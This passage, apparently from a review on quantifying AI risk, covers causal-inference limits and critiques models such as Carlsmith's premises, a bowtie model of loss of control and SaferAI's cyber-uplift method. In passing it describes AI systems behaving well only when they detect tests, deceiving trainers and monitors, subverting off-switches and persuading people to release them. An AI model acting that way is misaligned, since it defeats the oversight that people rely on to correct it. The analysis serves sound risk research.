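Assumptions about the form of the equations can also settle causal questions. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, note that if relationships are linear and all the variation follows the normal bell curve, the data cannot reveal the direction of an effect. With other kinds of variation they often can. Suppose X is the roll of one die and Y is X plus the roll of a second die. Y can take six values whatever X is, but the range of X depends on Y. If Y is 7, X could be anything from 1 to 6, and if Y is 12, X must be 6.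 This uneven spread shows that Y comes from X plus independent noise and not the other way round. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, cite a result that observations can identify every linear model with non-normal noise and no hidden confounders. Analysts of AI risk would struggle to justify such a model for true-or-false variables such as "the actor obtains help".

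Experiments can also reveal the causal graph. According to Ibeling and Icard, experimental data always do so if there are no hidden confounders and the model is "faithful", which means that no two variables look independent merely because effects cancel out exactly. They point out that, for a fixed graph, unfaithful models have measure zero. In AI safety, however, people may deliberately make effects cancel. If developers strengthen safeguards just enough to offset each gain in dangerous capability, capability and harm will look unrelated, just as a furnace's fuel use looks unrelated to indoor temperature in a house with a good thermostat. An analyst who assumed faithfulness would wrongly conclude that capability has no effect on harm.

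### Bounds without assumptions about confounding

A record that does not determine an effect can still limit its possible size. If every developer had safeguards, the 500 that already have them would cause 9 harms, as they do now. The record does not show how the other 500 would behave with safeguards, so they could cause anywhere from 0 to 500 harms. The total across all 1,000 developers would be between 9 and 509, so P(Y=1 | do(M=1)) lies between 0.9% and 50.9%.

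The same argument applies to the case where no developer has safeguards. The 500 without them already cause 42 harms, and the other 500 could cause anywhere from 0 to 500, so P(Y=1 | do(M=0)) lies between 4.2% and 54.2%.

Compared with no safeguards, universal safeguards could therefore lower the risk by as much as 53.3 percentage points or raise it by as much as 46.7. When the measure and the harm are both yes-or-no variables, this range is always exactly 100 points wide and always includes zero. Without further assumptions, data on who took a measure and who came to harm cannot show even whether the measure helps.

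The upper end is absurd, since it requires every developer now without safeguards to cause harm as soon as it adopts them. But ruling it out relies on knowledge about how safeguards work, which is not in the record.

### What a perfect experiment leaves open

Suppose a regulator could assign safeguards at random, with every developer complying, and found that 6% of developers caused harm without safeguards and 3% with them. This would establish the average effect of safeguards but not how often they prevent harm.

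Out of every 1,000 developers, the safeguards may prevent 30 of the 60 harms and cause none. Or they may prevent all 60 and cause 30 new ones at other developers, perhaps because a filter also blocks the security staff who would have stopped an attack. The experiment would give 6% and 3% in both cases. The probability that safeguards prevent harm at a given developer obeys

max(0, P(Y=1 | do(M=0)) − P(Y=1 | do(M=1))) ≤ P(prevented) ≤ min(P(Y=1 | do(M=0)), P(Y=0 | do(M=1))),

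which here means that it is anywhere between 3% and 6%. Combining the experiment with the original record does not narrow the range. The answer matters in practice: if safeguards cause 30 harms, engineers should be looking for them.

In a more extreme case from Bareinboim and colleagues, half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients in a randomised trial survive. The treatment may do nothing, in which case a patient who took it and died would have died anyway. Or it may save half of the patients and kill the other half, in which case the same patient would have survived without it. The trial cannot distinguish these possibilities, so it cannot determine whether the treatment caused that patient's death.

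If safeguards never cause a harm that would not have happened otherwise, the answer in the developer example is exactly 3%. An experiment could refute this assumption by finding a group of developers in which safeguards raise the rate of harm, but the absence of such a group would not prove it. Ibeling and Icard prove more generally that no amount of data could statistically verify an assumption strong enough to allow counterfactual conclusions from experiments in general, even when the order in which the variables occur is known.

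### Conditions that nobody has observed

Many AI risk pathways start from conditions that have not yet occurred, such as the release of a model more capable than any so far. The positivity assumption then fails, and even knowing the causal graph and measuring every confounder does not make up for the missing data.

In a variant of the example, pressure is measured but no developer under pressure has ever adopted safeguards. The 500 developers under pressure cause 50 harms, and total harm is 5.6%. If safeguards became universal, the developers without pressure would cause 5 harms and those under pressure anywhere from 0 to 500, so the risk would be between 0.5% and 50.5%. Measuring the confounder barely improves on the bounds from the original record.

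To get a single figure, the analyst has to extrapolate from developers without pressure, among whom safeguards cut the risk from 2% to 1%. If safeguards halve the risk everywhere, developers under pressure would cause harm 5% of the time, and overall risk would fall by 46%, to 3%. If safeguards instead remove one percentage point everywhere, developers under pressure would cause harm 9% of the time, and overall risk would fall by only 11%, to 5%. Both assumptions fit all the observations, so the analyst has to choose between them based on an understanding of how the safeguards work.

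A clean record is limited evidence that the next release will be safe. If 1,000 independent releases have caused no catastrophe, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of catastrophe is about 0.3% per release. That limit applies to the next release only if it resembles the earlier ones in everything that affects the risk, and a more capable model differs in ways that do.

To estimate uplift, the increase in attackers' success due to AI, an analyst needs to know how well attackers do without it. Jackson and colleagues expect reliable data on unaided attacks to become harder to obtain as people build AI into their operations in ways that outsiders cannot see. They suggest that analysts may eventually be able to estimate uplift only by recruiting participants and having some of them work without AI. Such a study would show how the recruits perform without AI, but not how a state's hacking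 unit would.

### Feedback loops

The hierarchy theorem and the adjustment formula both assume that no variable affects itself through a loop. Real pathways have loops, such as when successful attacks attract more attackers. Bongers, Forré and colleagues (2021), in *Foundations of structural causal models with cycles and latent variables*, extend the theory to models with cycles and find that many convenient properties no longer hold. For example, a model with cycles may have several solutions or none for a given setting of its background factors, whereas a model without cycles always has exactly one.

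A causal model with feedback can have more than one solution. Suppose each of two rival developers cuts corners on safety if, and only if, the other does. The equations hold if both cut corners and also if neither does, and the model assigns no probability to either outcome. If the risk of harm is 10% when both cut corners and 2% when neither does, the present risk could be anywhere from 2% to 10%. A law that makes one developer careful makes both careful, so the risk under the law is 2%. Because the model does not determine the present risk, the relative reduction could be anywhere from 0% to 80%.

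An intervention can also leave a model with no solution. An earlier version of the work, by Bongers, Peters and colleagues (2016), *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models*, has an abstract example with three variables that we can read as a race. Leaving out random noise, the equations are:

- The first developer's speed equals the second's.
- The second developer's speed equals the first's plus whatever slack the regulator allows.
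- The regulator's slack equals minus the first developer's speed, so the rules tighten as the race speeds up.

These equations have one solution. If a government fixes the slack at 1, the two speeds must be equal, but the second must also exceed the first by 1, so there is no solution. The regulator's reaction had been restraining the race, and fixing the rules at a constant level removes that restraint.

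An analyst can remove a loop by giving each variable a time, so that this month's attacks affect next month's attackers and no arrow runs backwards. The race then has a solution, in which both developers speed up without end. Simulation methods such as system dynamics use the same idea. This raises new questions about the starting point, the length of the delays and the strength of the loop, and a small error in measuring that strength can double the estimated harm. If every 10 successful attacks inspire 8 more, an initial 10 lead to 50 in total. If they inspire 9 more, the total is 100, and if they inspire 10 or more, the total grows without limit.

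Some causal loops can be analyzed without modeling when each effect occurs. Bongers and colleagues show that much of ordinary causal reasoning still applies if the model has a unique solution before and after every intervention of interest. *Causal Calculus in the Presence of Cycles, Latent Confounders and Selection Bias* (2019) develops a version of the do-calculus for models with cycles.

### Actors who adapt

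In a structural causal model, an intervention replaces one equation and leaves the others unchanged. This assumption is likely to fail for attackers, who change their methods in response to whatever stops them. Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued in the 1970s that relationships estimated under one policy may not hold under another because people adjust to the new policy.

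Different causal models can also fit the same data when attackers may adapt. Suppose all attackers use a method that works 6% of the time, and an alternative would work 4% of the time. They may use the better method out of habit or because they compared the two. If a safeguard halves the success rate of the usual method, attackers with a habit will succeed 3% of the time, while those who compare will switch and succeed 4% of the time. Data from before the safeguard cannot be used to tell which kind they are, because both kinds behave identically until the success rates change.

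Randomised trials may not settle these questions either. Suppose 1,000 attempts at misuse are spread evenly over ten AI models, and a regulator puts strong safeguards on five of them, picked at random. The attackers all move to the other five. The regulator then sees no misuse of the protected models and 200 attempts on each unprotected one, so the safeguards look completely successful, although the total is still 1,000. If the regulator protected all ten, attackers might give up or turn to models that anyone can download and modify. The trial doesn't show which would happen, because its comparison assumes that safeguards on one model do not affect misuse of the others.

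An analyst can deal with this by adding an equation for the attackers' choice, based on their goals and options. A measure then changes the options but not the equation. The model instead assumes that the attackers' goals are stable, which is probably more realistic but still an assumption, and it requires a list of alternatives that may omit the one attackers find. Where a trial is possible, randomising whole markets or periods instead of individual AI models would capture some of the switching. Jackson and colleagues consider methods designed for static systems a poor fit for AI-enabled attack and defence, where new capabilities and countermeasures keep changing each other's effects.

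### Variables that people can change in several ways

A structural causal model treats do(X=x) as one action with one effect, but some variables can be changed in several ways that have different effects. The philosophers Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines use the example of total cholesterol. The effect of raising it depends on whether the increase is in low-density cholesterol, which promotes heart disease, or high-density cholesterol, which in their example protects against it. "Raise total cholesterol" is therefore an ambiguous intervention.

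"Alignment", the degree to which an AI system has the goals its developer intends, is an obvious candidate for the same problem. Suppose an alignment score is the sum of two parts, each from 0 to 50. T measures how well the system behaves when it can tell that it is in a test, and W measures how well it behaves otherwise. The risk of harm is 10% minus 0.2 percentage points for each point of W, and T does not affect it. A system with 20 points on each part has a score of 40 and a risk of 6%.

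In the past, both parts have risen together, so systems with a score of 60 had 30 points on each and a risk of 4%. An analyst who models alignment as one variable will predict that raising the score to 60 lowers the risk to 4%. If the developer's training method raises only W, the risk will fall to 2%. If it only teaches the system to recognise tests and behave well in them, the risk will stay at 6%. The expression P(harm | do(score = 60)) has no definite value, and a randomised trial would measure only the effect of the training method the experimenters used.

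Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern study causal abstraction, which concerns when a simple model can stand in for a detailed one. Roughly, intervening in the detailed model and then summarising the result must give the same answer as summarising first and then intervening in the simple model. The alignment score would meet this condition if harm depended only on the sum of T and W, because every way of adding 20 points would then have the same effect. Since harm depends on more than the sum, the score fails, and the analyst has to split the variable or specify the action, writing do(training method = A) instead of do(alignment = 60).

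Good fit to the data does not show that a summary is legitimate. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) extends the causal hierarchy theorem to simplified models and proves that when such a model agrees with the detailed system at one level of the hierarchy, this almost never guarantees agreement at the next. A model of "alignment" and harm could reproduce every observed frequency and still be wrong about the effects of interventions. The same caution applies to other broad variables in AI risk models, such as "safety culture", "international coordination" or institutional strength.

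### How far assumptions and partial experiments narrow the range

These results rule out conclusions that come from data alone, and few analysts have only data. In the developer example, we can add assumptions one at a time and see how much each contributes:

| What the analyst accepts, in addition to the rows above | Harm if every developer has safeguards | Change from the present 5.1% |
|---|---|---|
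| The record of safeguards and harms | 0.9% to 50.9% | 82% fall to tenfold rise |
| Safeguards never cause a harm that would not have happened otherwise | 0.9% to 5.1% | 82% fall to no change |
| Developers now without safeguards would, if they had them, cause harm at least as often as those that have them now | 1.8% to 5.1% | 65% fall to no change |
| An experiment on one step, described below | 1.8% to 4.0% | 65% to 22% fall |
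| Pressure is measured and is the only confounder | 3.0% | 41% fall |

The assumption in the second row implies that harm cannot rise above its present level, which removes nine-tenths of the range. The assumption in the third row is that developers who decline safeguards are, if anything, less careful than those who adopt them.

The experiment in the fourth row concerns one early step of the pathway. Suppose the harm can occur only if an attacker gets dangerous help from a developer's AI system. Experimenters install the safeguards on the systems of a random sample of developers and ask skilled testers to get that help. The testers succeed with 4% of the systems. A pathway cannot be more likely than any step it requires, so at most 4% of developers can cause harm through it, whatever confounders affect the later steps. Experimenters can find this limit without staging an attack on a power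 grid. However, the testers must be as capable and persistent as real attackers, and the sample must be large enough to make the 4% reliable.

A government that had decided to require safeguards if they cut the risk by at least a fifth could act on the fourth row without measuring competitive pressure. Critics who expect forced adoption to make developers take more risks elsewhere might reject the second row. But because the 4% ceiling in the fourth row comes from the experiment, they could dispute that row's range only by arguing that the testers were too weak, or that carelessness gives attackers ways to cause the same harm without the AI system's help.

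## Models built on expert judgement

There are no past AI takeovers to count, and one cannot be staged with systems that do not exist yet. Analysts have therefore estimated the probability of takeover pathways using their own judgement or other people's. Most of the resulting models multiply conditional probabilities, and some do not include measures that might lower the risk.

### Carlsmith's six premises

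Most other models start from the one in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could gain from power over people. Carlsmith asks whether such systems will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, by 2070. His argument has six premises, and he gives each a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true.

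| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% |
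| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product of Carlsmith's probabilities for the six premises is about 5%. He calls this estimate "highly-unstable", and his low-end and high-end values for the premises give a range of about 0.1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, but the note gives only the new total, not the revised probabilities.

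Carlsmith says that he is not addressing which interventions could lower the risk, and the chain cannot answer that question by itself, because a measure that lowers one probability can raise a later one. Suppose that mandatory testing halved the fourth probability, but the systems that still passed were the ones best at hiding what they were doing, so that the fifth rose from 40% to 60%. The total would then fall only to 3.9%, a contraction of 25% instead of 50%. (The changes are invented.)

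The premises are also hard to interpret. Researchers who worked through them at a later workshop found that $1 trillion of damage was an unnatural milestone for some takeovers, such as a quiet one relying on manipulation and economic pressure. They also noted that the third premise can be true in a world that contains well-behaved AI systems as well as dangerous ones. Anyone estimating the fourth premise therefore has to average over worlds where well-behaved systems help with defence, worlds where early accidents have already provoked a strong response, and worlds where a dangerous system appears too quickly for anyone to respond. Some participants suggested splitting the third premise into the chance that someone builds a misaligned system and the difficulty of building an aligned one.

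### Mapping disagreements and combining experts

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project tried to represent several views of AI risk at once. It began with a conceptual graph of cruxes, the questions whose answers could change a person's overall opinion, such as how hard alignment will be or how fast AI will improve. An arrow in the graph means that the answer to one question should influence the answer to another, whether or not one event causes the other.

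Members of the project later put Carlsmith's chain into Analytica, a program that displays a model as a diagram and lets people change its inputs. Users set a probability for each of the six premises with a slider, and the model multiplies them. They can also load estimates from the AI safety researchers who reviewed Carlsmith's report at Open Philanthropy's request. The reviewers' median overall estimate is about 9%, but the estimates vary enormously, and a few reviewers gave no figures because they were reluctant to accept how Carlsmith divided up the problem.

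Users then decide how much weight to give each expert. They also weigh the whole chain against rougher comparisons, such as the poor record of past predictions of doom or the fate of other species once humans became more intelligent than them. The output is one probability that reflects all of these weights. The diagram does not represent interventions. Moving a slider changes someone's opinion about a premise, but the diagram does not show what would have to happen in the world to make that opinion right.

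The Analytica model also lets users express uncertainty about their own probabilities. As uncertainty about the probability of each of Carlsmith's premises grows, the median estimated risk of catastrophe drops from 5% to about 0.75%, which is strange because greater uncertainty alone is no reason to think catastrophe less likely.

A smaller case shows why. Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, and an analyst thinks each step's probability is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. If the doubts about the two steps are unrelated, the product has four equally likely values, 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. The median is 9%, but the mean is 25%, the same as if the analyst had put each step at 50%. Suppose instead that avoiding catastrophe requires two steps to go right, with the same doubts. The median risk is then 91% and the mean is 75%. Doubt therefore lowers the median risk from 25% to 9% in the first case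 and raises it from 75% to 91% in the second, but doesn't change the mean in either.

The mean is the right figure to use for the probability of a single event, and it hardly changes in the Analytica model. However, the model treats uncertainties about the premises as independent, which its builders acknowledge is probably wrong. If the two probabilities in the example are equally likely to be both 10% or both 90%, the mean rises from 25% to 41%. Uncertainty about how hard alignment is could well make an analyst unsure about several of Carlsmith's premises at once.

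### A race instead of a chain

In an entry to a 2023 Open Philanthropy essay contest, a modeller with experience in health economics tested how much the structure of Carlsmith's model matters. The modeller had searched the main online forums on AI risk and found many methods for estimating parameters but only one published structure, Carlsmith's. That structure ignores timing and gives the probability that AI ever reaches the point of catastrophe, whereas the essay considers the probability that AI reaches it before researchers solve alignment or some other disaster strikes.

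The numbers came from the modeller's 2022 survey of people concerned with AI risk. On average, respondents gave a 9.7% chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI if someone invents advanced AI. Their median date for an AI catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, depending on how the modeller asked, and their median date for solving alignment was 2060.

The simulation models which of three events happens first: out-of-control AI, a complete solution to alignment, or an unrelated catastrophe such as a pandemic, a lasting totalitarian regime or the deliberate misuse of AI. Out-of-control AI can happen only through Carlsmith's steps. The modeller fixed the probability of every step at the survey's average and varied only the dates, so that any change came from the structure. Each run drew dates at random from the survey answers, with AI always arriving before 2070. Over thousands of runs, the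 probability of an out-of-control AI catastrophe was 6.7%, compared with 9.8% in a chain that ignored time.

The spread of the dates explains the difference. If everything happened on its median date, alignment would always arrive three to six years too late. But about a fifth of the respondents expected alignment to come before catastrophe, and a model that uses only the medians leaves them out. Once the dates vary, something else happens first in roughly a third of the cases in which AI would otherwise have caused a catastrophe. Sometimes that is another disaster, so the world becomes safer by less than a third.

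The race model uses dates, which the chain has no place for, so the two models' inputs are not exactly the same. Still, the answer fell by about a third with every probability unchanged. The modeller concludes that AI risk analysts should spend less effort on refining parameters and more on criticising structures. The essay does not claim that the race is the better model in general. The race model treats alignment as a single, perfect solution, assumes that research is limited by time rather than money or expertise, and leaves out how governments would react. Carlsmith's coarser chain includes no assumptions about these things, so it can't be wrong about them.

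The race can also represent an intervention, which the chain cannot. When the modeller moved the invention of AI from 2024 to 2070, the risk of an out-of-control AI catastrophe roughly halved. That estimate holds only if alignment research would go just as fast without advanced systems to study. If researchers need such systems to make progress, a delay would also postpone the solution and so reduce the risk by less.

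### Networks with several causes

A specialist in reasoning under uncertainty rebuilt the argument as a Bayesian network for a 2022 competition run by the Future Fund, another philanthropic funder. The network uses the means, motive and opportunity of a murder trial. In the network, an AI can cause a catastrophe only if someone has built it and it has enough power (means), misaligned goals (motive) and a way round human control (opportunity). The network also includes people's incentive to build and deploy the AI, which falls if they can see the danger.

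The author set the following probabilities for 2070:

- 65% that the hardware is available and affordable
- 65% that a workable design exists
- 20% that the systems into which people put the AI give it enough levers to cause a catastrophe
- 40% that the people deploying the AI do not understand those systems well
- 50% that they cannot recognise the AI's own dangerous features

Tables of conditional probabilities connect the model's inputs to the outcome. A simulation that drew 10,000 sets of inputs for each year gave a 1.68% chance of catastrophe by 2070, with a standard deviation of 1.25 percentage points, and a 6.53% chance by 2100. If someone has built an artificial general intelligence, the chance by 2070 is 5.32%.

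We can check the 2070 figure by hand with the central values from the tables. The chance that hardware, design and levers are all present is 0.65 × 0.65 × 0.20, or 8.45%. If they are, the chance that the AI has misaligned goals and can escape control is 47%. If that is also true, the chance that somebody builds such an AI and it causes a catastrophe is about 40%. Multiplying 8.45%, 47% and 40% gives 1.6%, close to the simulated figure.

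The hand calculation also reveals a likely mistake. The 65% for a workable design comes from Carlsmith, whose first premise is that building such systems will be possible and affordable. The network then multiplies by another 65% for affordable hardware, so it probably counts affordability twice. With only one 65% factor, the estimate is 2.4%.

If we accept the network's arrows as causal, we can use it to answer questions about interventions, though its author does not. Suppose a new inspection method made an AI's dangerous features visible to everyone who might deploy it. No arrow in the graph points into that variable, so the calculation is simple. The 1.6% falls to 0.23%, a reduction of 85%. This depends almost entirely on one entry in the tables, which assumes that only 1% of people who could see that an AI was powerful, misaligned and uncontrollable would still want it. The author calls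 entries of this kind speculative. If competition led 30% to go ahead anyway, the reduction would be only 23%. The doubtful second 65% affects neither reduction, because it cancels out when we divide one risk by the other.

### Extracting networks from written arguments

Building such a network by hand takes an expert a long time, and a 2025 thesis proposes to automate the work. Its chapter *Context and Theoretical Foundations* describes a method that looks for a text's claims, how they support or challenge one another, the writer's unstated assumptions and the phrases that express doubt. The method turns these into a map of the argument and then into a Bayesian network. Readers can then compare several writers' arguments and see which premises the writers dispute.

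The chapter also holds that the networks can evaluate policies because Pearl's do-calculus applies to them, but that doesn't follow for a network taken from an argument. In the chapter's example of rain, a lawn sprinkler and wet grass, the arrows are causal because everyone knows how rain and sprinklers work. In an argument, the link between two claims often runs from evidence to conclusion. A writer might say, "AI companies are racing, because they release models before testing them properly." The hasty releases are evidence of the race, which causes them. A network with an arrow from releases to racing would predict that banning hasty releases ends the race.

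Errors can also enter the numbers when a text is turned into a network. The chapter's summary of Carlsmith, which it attributes to the MTAIR project, lists six probabilities that multiply to 6.4%, but gives the total as 5%. Several of the six differ from Carlsmith's.

### A bowtie model of loss of control

Engineers in hazardous industries often draw a bowtie diagram, with an unwanted event in the middle, its possible causes on the left and consequences on the right. Barriers on the left are meant to prevent the event, and barriers on the right to limit the damage. A June 2026 preprint, which has not been peer reviewed, applies this method to the loss of human control over advanced AI by 2070. Its diagram has six threats, including recursive self-improvement (an AI repeatedly making itself more capable), deceptive behaviour and the subversion of off-switches, and six consequences, from collapsing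 infrastructure to human extinction.

Each threat has a starting probability, and each barrier has a probability of failing. Deception, for example, starts at 20%, and its three barriers fail 60%, 50% and 45% of the time, which leaves 2.7%. The model adds up the results for the six threats. Every input has a low, a most likely and a high value, and 1,000 random combinations of inputs gave a median total of 12.8%, with 90% of the results between 11.3% and 14.4%.

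That interval is far too narrow to reflect how uncertain the estimate is. The simulation draws each input independently, so high values for some inputs offset low values for others, but experts who are too optimistic about one barrier are probably too optimistic about the rest. The total would be about 4% if every input took its low value and about 30% if every input took its high value. In the paper's sensitivity test, changing only the six starting probabilities moved the total from 8.2% to 17.9%.

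The model also assumes that the barriers fail independently. But an AI that can deceive its trainers can probably deceive its monitors too. If the three barriers against deception tended to fail together, that threat alone could contribute up to 9%. The authors acknowledge that correlated failures may make their total too low.

The inputs are weaker than the format suggests. For example, the 60% failure rate for containment comes partly from accounts of role-playing games in which one person plays an AI and tries to persuade another to let it out. According to the appendix, no direct quotation supports the range for this rate, or many of the other ranges.

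The severity score also appears to contain an error. The paper reports an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10 and concludes that, even if control is lost, safeguards would keep the damage low in most cases. But the formula multiplies each consequence by the 12.8% chance of losing control. Without that factor the score is about 14, which exceeds the scale's maximum because the formula adds six consequences that could all happen. The 1.85 is therefore not evidence that safeguards would limit the damage after control is lost.

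The bowtie can represent interventions because its barriers are measures that people could strengthen. By the paper's estimate, better alignment techniques would lower the risk from 12.8% to 11.5% at the optimistic end of the range. A perfect technique would remove three of the six threats and nearly half of the total risk. Both figures assume that strengthening a barrier leaves every other number unchanged, and a causal model would have to justify that assumption.

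### Should such figures guide policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that governments should not rely on any of these totals. In October 2026 they republished their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* with a new preface, in which they say that estimates have become no more rigorous since the original. They argue that putting a number on a risk does not make the estimate credible, and that a forecaster can persuade a sceptic only by induction from past cases, deduction from a theory or subjective judgement.

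Estimating risk by induction requires a reference class, a set of past events similar to the one in question. Insurers have one for car accidents, and their estimates might vary by about 20% depending on the data they choose. For human extinction by AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass casualties as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these is relevant to the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it. Estimating risk by deduction requires a reliable theory. Scientists can calculate the risk of an asteroid strike because it concerns a purely physical system, but no comparable theory covers AI and the societies that use it. The models in this section rest on the remaining method, subjective judgement, whatever their structure.

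The essay also argues that when a government in a liberal democracy restricts people's freedom, it owes them reasons that they could not reasonably reject. If it banned the open release of AI models, which would heavily burden some companies and users, it would have to explain the probability behind the ban. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises a panel that forecasts AI progress. They also don't object to research on AI risk, and they accept that forecasts of that risk may help private decision-makers.

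The usual reply is that an explicit structure supplies some of the missing explanation, because people can see where the total comes from and what would change it. Without a visible structure, nobody could have found the double-counted 65% or the faulty severity score, or tested what happens when events have dates. Structure can also direct research. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches the claims it examines to Carlsmith's premises, so evidence that AI systems know when they are being tested, or that they seek power, bears on a specific premise. Carlsmith adds that people who care about the future are betting on it whether or not they write down a forecast. A government that does not restrict open models is also acting on an opinion about the danger.

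MTAIR's members cite a model that helped settle a decades-long dispute among oil companies, environmental groups, fishermen and public agencies over what to do with old oil platforms off Santa Barbara. The model focused discussion on specific assumptions and options, and 20 of the 22 organisations agreed on a plan, which California then wrote into law. The case suggests that a shared model could also improve arguments about AI risk, but it gives no reason to expect such a model to be accurate. Engineers know a good deal about removing platforms, but nobody has comparable knowledge of the last steps of an AI takeover.

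Some critics of doom probabilities also want the steps laid out. In a Breakthrough Journal essay, two longtime critics of environmental alarmism urge people to examine the pathways to catastrophe and the mathematics behind the claims. They discuss a 2025 study in which the research organisation RAND judged that AI could not cause extinction through nuclear war, because there are too few warheads, but might do so by secretly producing powerful greenhouse gases. They ask why an AI that could secretly take over factories to make the gases could not also make more warheads. Although they claim no expertise in AI, they could raise this objection because the study had spelled out its scenarios.

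The financial columnist Tim Harford, writing in September 2026, doubts that exchanging estimates of the overall probability of doom helps anyone decide anything. He recalls a mainframe manufacturer whose planners had carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. The forecast might have been perfectly accurate and still useless to them, because they had not considered that laptops and game consoles might meet that demand instead of mainframes. Similarly, even if a 10% probability of doom were exactly right, a government could not tell from it whether to spend money on testing, security or a treaty.

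Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no one has validated any of these models. An explicit structure makes an overall estimate easier to criticise, but not necessarily accurate. The estimates in this section range from under 2% to almost 13%, though they concern slightly different events. The bowtie study also illustrates their warning that numbers can make guesses look like measurements, since its interval is three percentage points wide but rests largely on inferred inputs. A government that cited one of these estimates to justify a costly ban would have no good answer to a citizen who preferred another.

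The objection is weaker against other uses of the models. In the murder-trial network, making dangers visible reduces the risk by the same percentage whether the 65% is counted once or twice, so that percentage can be sound even when the total is wrong. The percentage depends on how many people would deploy an AI they knew to be dangerous, but that question is narrower than the probability of doom, and observers can gather evidence on it from how companies behave now. An official could reasonably use the network to decide what to investigate, but using it to claim an 85% reduction would run into the original objection, because that figure rests on somebody's guess of 1%.

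Forecasters can also test their accuracy on smaller events. Harford describes a project in which AI systems forecast losses caused by AI, ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand deaths up to a tenth of the world's population. The smaller losses may well happen soon enough to test the forecasts. A good record on them would be weaker evidence about Carlsmith's fifth premise, because an accident that costs a billion pounds might not involve an AI system that resists correction.

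## Models fed by tests and incidents

Analysts can measure some parts of a pathway by scoring AI systems on tests, running experiments with human volunteers and studying past attacks. Each kind of measurement covers only a few steps, so analysts still have to use judgement where measurements are missing.

### From a test score to an expected loss

The research organisation SaferAI has developed a method for turning test scores into estimates of harm. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, present it as an alternative to the safety frameworks of AI companies, which set thresholds for an AI model's capabilities but do not measure the resulting risk. With their method, a developer could conclude, for example, that if a model scores above a certain level on a certain test, it can be 90% confident that expected damage will exceed $1 billion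 a year. The method has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios. Analysts combine types of actor, target and attack. For cyberattacks this gives 560 combinations, and they keep a few that are plausible and representative.
2. Divide each scenario into factors. The expected yearly loss is the number of actors, times the attempts each makes in a year, times the probability that an attempt succeeds, times the damage from each success.
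3. Estimate the baseline, which is the value of each factor without AI, from past attacks, published statistics and expert review.
4. Choose tests whose scores are relevant to the factors.
5. Estimate the uplift by asking experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system with a given score.
6. Combine the estimates in a simulation.

For the fourth step, SaferAI uses benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems. Experiments with volunteers would be more informative, but they are expensive and soon go out of date because each one covers a particular AI model. Reports of incidents involving AI are still too scarce.

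The fifth step links a benchmark score to a probability. The analysts rank the benchmark's tasks by difficulty and pick about five. For each one, experts imagine an AI system that reliably solves that task and everything easier but usually fails at anything harder. They then estimate, for example, how often a criminal group with full access to that system would succeed. Connecting these estimates gives a curve that analysts can use to estimate the probability for any new AI model from its score.

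The experts are estimating the effect of an intervention: what would happen if attackers had this system. The benchmark score is measured, but the arrow from capability to successful attacks rests on the experts' judgement. The score is also an imperfect measure of capability, because developers can raise it by training a model on the benchmark's tasks.

Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between them. The experts then discuss their answers and revise them. The analysts fit a curve to each final answer. For a probability they use a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For other quantities they use a stretched version called PERT, whose mean depends on its lowest value a, most likely value m and highest value b:

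mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

If the most likely damage from an attack is $200,000, but it could be anywhere from $100,000 to $1.2 million, the mean is $350,000. The long upper tail pulls the mean above the most likely value.

A Monte Carlo simulation draws a random value for each factor from its curve, calculates the loss, and repeats this many times to produce a range of possible losses. All the values in a given round come from the same expert, since someone who expects AI to help attackers in one way probably expects it to help in others. Suppose one expert thinks AI raises each of the four factors by 10% and another thinks it doubles them all. Their overall multipliers are 1.46 and 16, which average 8.7. If the simulation picked an expert separately for each factor, the average would be 5.8.

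### Following one scenario

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs (fraudulent messages that trick people into revealing information) to espionage by a leading state. One scenario concerns criminal groups that hold small companies' data to ransom. With invented numbers, the calculation for it looks like this:

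| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 | 1.2 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 25 | 1.25 |
| Probability that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 7.5% | 1.5 |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $220,000 | 1.1 |
| Expected yearly loss | $20 million | $49.5 million | 2.5 |

The probability of success is itself the product of the probabilities of the necessary steps. If an attack has three such steps with probabilities of 50%, 40% and 25%, its chance of success is 5%. If AI raises the first to 60% and the second to 50%, that chance rises to 7.5%. To see which factor matters most, the analysts compare the logarithms of the multipliers. In this example, the higher success rate accounts for about 45% of the increase and the greater damage for about 10%.

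The real version has ten factors with five levels of difficulty each, so a full round takes 50 estimates per expert. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. The benchmarks were Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws. The analysts' "state of the art" setting dates from October 2025 and is based on top scores of 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. A second setting, "saturation", represents an AI system that can solve every task.

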